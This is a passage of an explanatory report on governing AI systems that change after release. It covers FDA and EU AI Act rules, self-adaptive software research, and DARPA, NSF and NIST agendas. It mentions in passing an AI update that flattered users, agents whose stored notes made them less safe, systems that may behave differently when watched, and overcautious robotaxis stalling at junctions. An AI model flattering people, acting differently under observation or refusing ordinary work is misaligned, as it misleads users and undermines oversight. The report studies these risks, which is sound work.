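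The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts. According to FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change*, a separate FDA draft on plans for medical devices in general recommends including "only a limited number" of changes. The approach therefore suits a manufacturer that releases a few well-understood updates better than one whose device learns from every patient. Participants in the Pennsylvania workshop identified a lack of statistical tools for retraining medical systems on new data while still evaluating them rigorously.

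### The European answer

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as many medical devices and software for screening job applicants. These systems have to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment for any substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same user.

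Under Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, a change is substantial if it may affect whether the system meets the requirements or if it alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial as long as the provider determined them in advance and included them in the initial assessment and its technical documentation.

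Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For recruitment software, this could mean checking whether it learns only from people it recommended, much as the lender never sees how rejected applicants would have repaid. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. Drift detectors can help with this, but providers still need some correct answers to compare the system's outputs with.

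It is too early to judge how these rules work. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses cases that remain unclear. For example, a shop's recruitment software might be retrained every year on the latest applications, and its accuracy for different groups of applicants might shift slightly. Its supplier might also replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Whether either change counts as substantial depends largely on whether it was anticipated in the first assessment. Providers therefore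 have a reason to describe future changes broadly, but assessors need descriptions specific enough to test.

In another of CERRE's examples, an update to one system causes problems in another. Hospital software estimates each patient's risk before an operation, and a second program uses that estimate to set its alarms afterwards. Suppose the second program uses sensitive alarms for patients with a risk above 10%. An update correctly lowers an elderly patient's estimate from 12% to 8%, so she now gets the less sensitive alarms. The update was part of an approved plan, and nobody changed the second program. But the second program's makers had tested it with the old estimates, so it may now miss complications. Testing the two together would reveal this, but they come from different suppliers, and each supplier's assessment covers only its own product.

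### Changes that nobody listed

Neither approval system has a special procedure for changes that the manufacturer couldn't foresee, so a significant one needs a new review. This is sensible when engineers make the change, because they know about it and can wait. But a system that changes itself may be treating patients differently before anyone realises that a review is due.

A regulator could instead approve limits on the result rather than a list of changes. The system could then learn anything as long as, for example, it still found 90% of pneumonias. FDA asks for specific, planned changes, so it would probably reject such an open-ended plan. It would have good reason to, because a limit on the average would allow the 300 new mistakes in the earlier example. Limits work better where engineers can enforce them at every moment, as with the warehouse vehicle's braking distance.

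Changes to an agent's memory and tools can also go unreviewed. The FDA and EU rules apply to the whole device or system, so in principle a stored note or a new tool counts as a change if it affects safety. But the model's version number stays the same and there may be no release to review, even if new notes have made the agent less safe, as happened in Zhao and colleagues' study.

Rules that apply only to the model leave a larger gap. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that approving a model based on tests before release becomes less effective as more of a system's ability comes from outside the model. It cites a small open model that matched larger reasoning models after researchers gave it more computing time per question and a better way of combining its attempts. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language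 model a debugger and a code browser, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. A developer can't test every combination of tools before release. Continual learning adds the risk that a model loses its safety training through use.

The researchers suggest that developers test what someone with given resources could get a model to do, and repeat the tests when new techniques appear. Companies that build much more capable systems from a model would take on some of the responsibility. Several of the researchers work for Google DeepMind, which would benefit from sharing that responsibility, though the builder knows best which tools it added. They also discuss the objection that the underlying model still limits what tools can achieve. That limit is a good reason to keep testing models, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether last month's test still covers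 an agent with new tools.

General-purpose assistants are the hardest case for the EU's rules, because they may have no conformity assessment to compare a change with. CERRE gives the example of personnel staff who use an office assistant to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. At some point the assistant is doing high-risk work, but nobody has released a new version or decided to use it for recruitment. An agent with access to the company's files might start comparing candidates without a specific request.

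A company can make such an agent easier to approve by treating its memory, tools and permissions as part of the version. It could save a copy of the memory every night, run the flip tests with that copy, and restore the last copy that passed if the agent makes too many new mistakes. Adding a tool would require a new review. Fixed permissions would still apply between tests. For example, an agent that needs a person's consent for any payment over €100 keeps that limit whatever it learns. But it could still make fifty payments of €90, so the company also needs a limit on the total.

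## What research has been proposed, and how far has it got?

Spending limits for agents and approval rules for updates each deal with one part of the problem. Several research communities have drawn up broader agendas, but they disagree about the central problem. Engineers of self-adaptive software see it as uncertainty about the conditions a system will meet, while machine-learning safety researchers see it as accidents, in which a system does harm its designers didn't intend. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded work on forgetting and on surprises. Participants in a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for safety guarantees, and the standards institute NIST asked what people need to monitor systems in use.

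### Software that reconfigures itself

Self-adaptive software changes its own settings or structure while it runs. *Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems*, by Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, describes the usual design, a loop in which the software monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a new configuration and executes the plan. Engineers call this a MAPE-K loop, after the initials of the four steps and the knowledge about the system that they share.

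For example, a web shop has four servers that can each handle 100 requests a second. Monitoring shows 450 requests a second coming in, and analysis finds that the servers can handle only 400. The software plans for six servers, which leaves spare capacity, and starts two more. The knowledge in this loop is the figure of 100 requests per server. If customers begin uploading photos and each server can handle only 60 requests a second, six servers will be too few, but the software can remeasure and correct the figure. If the bottleneck is a database that all the servers share, correcting the figure won't help, because the software's model doesn't include the database.

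Engineers distinguish parametric uncertainty, where a value in the model is unknown, from structural uncertainty, where the model has the wrong form. In *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues report that most research has dealt with parametric uncertainty and little with structural. This gap is serious because structural errors can be dangerous. For example, the adaptive controller that Rohrs and colleagues simulated became unstable because its designers' model left out the fast dynamics. Weyns and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from health economics, where analysts average several models or estimate how far a model departs from reality.

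The field's first roadmap, *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, de Lemos and colleagues, 2009), came out of a January 2008 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It divided the work into four parts: describing adaptive systems, stating their requirements, engineering their feedback loops, and gaining assurance that they work. Requirements usually list what a system "shall" do. The roadmap proposed loosening some of them so that a system may do one thing as long as it also does another. For example, the web shop's software might be allowed to switch off product recommendations as long as customers can always pay.

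Cheng and colleagues also warned that feedback loops can interfere with one another. Suppose that when the shop's pages load slowly, one loop starts more servers and another switches off recommendations. Both then detect spare capacity and reverse their changes, and the slowdown returns. Control engineers reduce such interference by running loops at different speeds, for instance by adjusting recommendations every minute and servers every hour. Monitoring can also slow a system down by more than the adaptation speeds it up.

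In *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems*, written after another Dagstuhl seminar in 2010, de Lemos, Giese and colleagues (2011) added four topics to the first roadmap, including how to test software while it runs and how to adapt without a central controller. They thought the first roadmap's challenges were still valid and that it was too early to reassess its conjectures.

In June 2023, 30 researchers met in Bertinoro, Italy, to discuss uncertainty. Drawing on the seminar, Weyns and colleagues called for research on how uncertainty spreads from one part of a system to another, as it did when an updated risk estimate changed the alarms in CERRE's hospital example. They also called for research on how machine learning reduces some uncertainties and adds others, and on how people can express their values to software. In one proposal, each person has a trusted program, the Connector,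 which stores their values and negotiates on their behalf. A second program, the Mediator, weighs those values against the law and the system's own requirements, and an outside auditor checks everyone involved. Nobody has yet worked out how to turn human values into something software can measure.

The field has made progress on known unknowns. Engineers can build loops that re-estimate a model's figures during operation and check whether a planned configuration will meet its goals. But in 2009 researchers wanted a language for expressing uncertainty, and in 2023 they still wanted notations for how uncertainties spread and interact.

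Much of the support for the idea that self-adaptive systems can cope with unanticipated changes is opinion. Hezavehi and colleagues surveyed 51 researchers, all working in the field, in 2021 or earlier, and over 70% believed that engineers can build such systems. Gheibi and Weyns simulated a sensor network that gives this view some support, but it coped well only when an operator ranked the new classes.

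### Lists of safety problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and others, is an early and widely cited list from machine learning. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of its problems with real cases:

- Safe exploration means learning by trial without causing harm along the way.
- Avoiding negative side effects means reaching a goal without doing damage that the goal doesn't mention.
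- Scalable oversight means supervising a system when checking its work is too expensive to do often.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was collecting data on public roads, so the case fits the description of unsafe exploration. The woman was outside a crosswalk, and the software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident to an "inadequate safety culture".

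Two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had hit a truck in Florida because its software did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, but he relied on it too much to be ready. In both cases, the people responsible for using an existing safety feature did not use it. Raji and Dobbe conclude that a vocabulary centred on designers' intentions and technical flaws leaves out management, users and the interests of other people affected.

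Their example for oversight is an IBM Watson tool for cancer treatment, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the tool learned from guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 a new drug changed the guidelines for lung cancer after a study of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Four cases would not be enough to change Watson's predictions. This example supports the social criticism less well, since the difficulty is largely technical. A system that learns from frequencies needs many cases to adopt a new rule that doctors can accept after a few. Keeping such rules in documents that staff can edit would avoid the problem.

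A few selected cases can't show how often organisations are to blame, and the cars' software did fail. Still, other cases support the criticism. Ground control didn't warn the pilot of X-15-3, and OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update even though some expert testers felt something was off.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues covered more of this ground in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They grouped the work into four problems: withstanding hazards, detecting them, giving systems the right aims, and protecting systems from outside threats such as cyberattacks. They named competitive pressure as a source of danger and cited Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. They also pointed to organisations with good safety records, such as air traffic control, as models for operating AI. The criticism of the 2016 list applies only partly to this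 one. For robustness and monitoring, however, the paper mostly proposes research on benchmarks, training methods and detectors.

One of its examples shows how hard rare inputs are to handle. A driver has to obey a stop sign that is tilted or partly hidden but ignore one printed on a shirt, mounted on an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for tests under extreme and unusual conditions, including environments that change in response to the system's outputs. They also wanted systems that adapt to a changing world and withstand false data planted after release. It is hard to meet both requirements, because a system that learns quickly from new data also learns quickly from planted data.

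### What two DARPA programmes measured

DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme (L2M) tested systems that learn one task after another. According to *L2Explorer* (2022), the programme's measures included how well a system keeps old skills, whether learning one task helps with later or earlier ones, and how the system compares with one trained on a single task.

*Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (2025) gives a formula for the effect on earlier tasks, called backward transfer. If J(t, i) is the score on task i after learning t tasks, then

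BWT = [ (J(t, 1) − J(1, 1)) + … + (J(t, t−1) − J(t−1, t−1)) ] / (t − 1).

Suppose an agent scores 80 on task A and 70 on task B just after learning each. After learning task C, it scores 65 on A, 72 on B and 90 on C. Its backward transfer is (−15 + 2)/2 = −6.5, so it lost more on the earlier tasks than it gained. Its average score across the three tasks is 75.7. Another agent learns each task only to a score of 60 and forgets nothing. Its backward transfer is zero, which looks better, but its average score is only 60.

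According to *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023), the L2M evaluators discovered early on that one number wasn't enough to evaluate a system. They used several measures and repeated each system's whole "lifetime" of training to get reliable averages. They didn't try to name a best system, because different environments called for different strategies. Some of the measures are also ambiguous. In *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022), a relative performance above 1 can mean that a system learned faster than a single-task learner, ended up better, or both.

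The 2025 roadmap applies similar measures to language-model agents, so this part of the programme's approach remains in use. The measures are harder to apply in the field because someone must know when one task ends and the next begins, and must retest the system on old tasks using answers that are still correct.

The other programme, SAIL-ON, dealt with surprises. *NovPhy* (2023) gives the programme's definition of novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in an agent's model of the world. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that DARPA paid some teams to create novelties and others to build agents that could detect and handle them. This division keeps the same developers from designing both the surprise and the response. The teams sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules,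 goals and events. But with a shared list of levels, developers also know what kinds of surprise to prepare for.

One of the test environments was the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports results from an evaluator that DARPA funded separately. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents, and at some point the evaluator introduced a novelty, a change that lasted for the remaining games. The evaluator used three types of novelty, each at three levels of difficulty.

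The team's agent won 76% of games without novelty. With novelty, it won more often than its best competitor in eight of the nine conditions. Its detection scores ranged from 32% to 90% and were a poor guide to how well it played. In one condition, it scored only 32% on detection but won 82% of games. In another, it scored 48% but won 29%, slightly more than the 25% expected if all four players were equally good. Evidently, some novelties do little harm even if an agent misses them, and noticing others fairly often isn't enough to play well. These are one team's results in one game, so they don't show what the programme achieved overall.

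*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) uses a test scenario in which an agent gets 1 point for understanding the novelty and completing the mission, half a point for understanding just enough to justify calling the mission off, and nothing for a failed mission. Unlike a win rate, this scoring gives an agent some credit for calling off a mission when it has good reason to.

### A request for guarantees

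The NSF workshop in February 2025 brought together researchers from control engineering, verification, machine learning and language technology. Their report, *Science of Safe AI*, recommends that developers make safety a design goal from the start instead of checking for it at the end. It describes three kinds of assurance, all of which run into problems after deployment.

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in some set. A typical property is local robustness:

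f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

If x is a picture of a stop sign, the formula means that no change smaller than ε can alter the program's answer. Researchers hold a yearly competition for tools that prove such properties, but the tools don't work well on large networks. The property is also narrow, since fog can change the picture far more than ε allows, and the formula doesn't specify what the program should do about a stop sign on a shirt.

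Statistical guarantees suit large systems better, but drift can invalidate them and they can miss rare failures. Run-time monitoring usually has no correct answers to check the system's outputs against.

Participants also worried that planning for an exaggerated worst case could make a system too cautious and therefore less safe, which recalls the robotaxis that stood still at San Francisco's junctions. They did not settle when a language-model agent should change its parameters and when it should write a note instead. The Qwen experiments have since provided some evidence, but only for one small model and a few tasks.

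The report argues that governments should fund safety research because companies give safety a lower priority when it is hard to profit from. Many participants held grants from the NSF programme behind the workshop, which gives them an interest in that conclusion. But the argument is plausible for tools that would help every developer without giving any one an advantage.

### What practitioners say they need for monitoring

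NIST published Rao and colleagues' report on monitoring in March 2026, under the number AI 800-4. It rests on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 members of a NIST consortium. That adds up to 216 people, although the report gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and passages from the papers into six categories:

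| Category | Question for the operator | Examples of what stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Missing baselines and correct answers; drift that is hard to detect |
| Operations | Is the service steady? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Little research on how users and systems change each other |
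| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Systems that may behave differently when watched |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Changing rules; little tracking of forbidden uses |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people in general? | No settled measures of benefit |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and security a smaller one. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the 87 papers aren't a random sample. The reviewers found many of them through earlier papers' references or participants' suggestions.

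Some barriers affect every category. There are no trusted standards for methods and tools, and vendors release new features faster than operators can work out how to monitor them. Monitoring costs money and requires experts who are hard to hire. Companies have little incentive to publish their failures. The developer of a model often doesn't know how a customer's product uses it. If anyone can download the model's parameters, the developer may be unable to track its use and can't recall it.

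To judge whether an assistant is safe, an operator may need to know whether its users are children or doctors. Detailed logs would help, but they may contain personal data that the operator can't legally share. User feedback is a weak substitute because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

The open questions are who should monitor these systems, what they should monitor, how often, why and by what methods. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The answer is partly statistical, since an operator who gets ten labels a day needs about two months to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%, even if the dashboard refreshes every second. Deciding how large a fall is acceptable and who pays for the labels takes more than statistics.

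Another participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. The question matters especially for adaptive systems. Suppose a team compares each version only with the one before and accepts a drop in performance of up to half a percentage point each time. Performance could then fall by five points over ten updates without raising an alarm. The team would notice the decline if it also compared every version with the original.

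The report is useful as a record of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't test any monitoring method or establish which barrier does the most harm. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and are close to word for word but not exact. The literature review ended in June 2025. The report focuses on generative AI, so it gives little attention to the problems of flight controllers or sensor networks.

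### Where the agendas conflict

The sharpest conflict is between changing a system and proving things about it. De Lemos and colleagues want software to make all necessary adaptations itself, and Behdin and colleagues want many systems to keep learning indefinitely. But a proof about a neural network generally covers only one set of parameters. Engineers can pursue both aims by proving something about a fixed safeguard, as with the warehouse vehicle's brakes, and letting the rest change. This is harder for an agent that writes emails, because nobody has an equally simple definition of danger for it.

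People also have different roles in these agendas. In the 2011 roadmap, they set goals and leave operation to the software. Under the NSF workshop's proposal, pilots and other operators could override a system in exceptional conditions. The Tesla crash is a reason to doubt that someone who rarely has to act will be ready when needed. If the software normally runs everything, operators need regular practice or a fallback that doesn't depend on their reacting quickly.

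Privacy is another point of conflict. In the Bertinoro proposal, only the Connector and Mediator store a model of the user, and the system itself does not. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted to know more about users and their intentions. A Connector could report broad facts, such as that the user is a child, without revealing a name, but the operator would then have to trust a program it doesn't control.

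Despite these conflicts, the agendas share several proposals. Much of the best evidence for them comes from studies outside the agendas themselves:

| Proposal | Strongest result so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep measuring systems after release | Betting tests let operators check after every case, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Prompt correct answers, and evidence that monitoring prevents harm |
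| Prepare systems for surprises | In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, an agent beat its best competitor's win rate in eight of nine conditions | Similar results outside games and simulations |
| Learn new tasks without losing old ones | Self-distillation kept a small language model at or above its starting level on three tasks | Comparison with a frozen copy in a live product |
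| Enforce safety rules during operation | SafeCoEvo cut an agent's unsafe outcomes from 74.7% to 14.0% | Tests with new kinds of attack and with late or missing feedback |
| Study systems in real use | In a trial with 105,934 women, screening found 80.5% of cancers with software and 73.8% without | Trials that follow a system through repeated updates |
| Keep people able to correct the system | Feedback from a scripted operator raised a simulated network's average utility from 0.68 to 0.79 | Tests with real operators who are busy and sometimes wrong |
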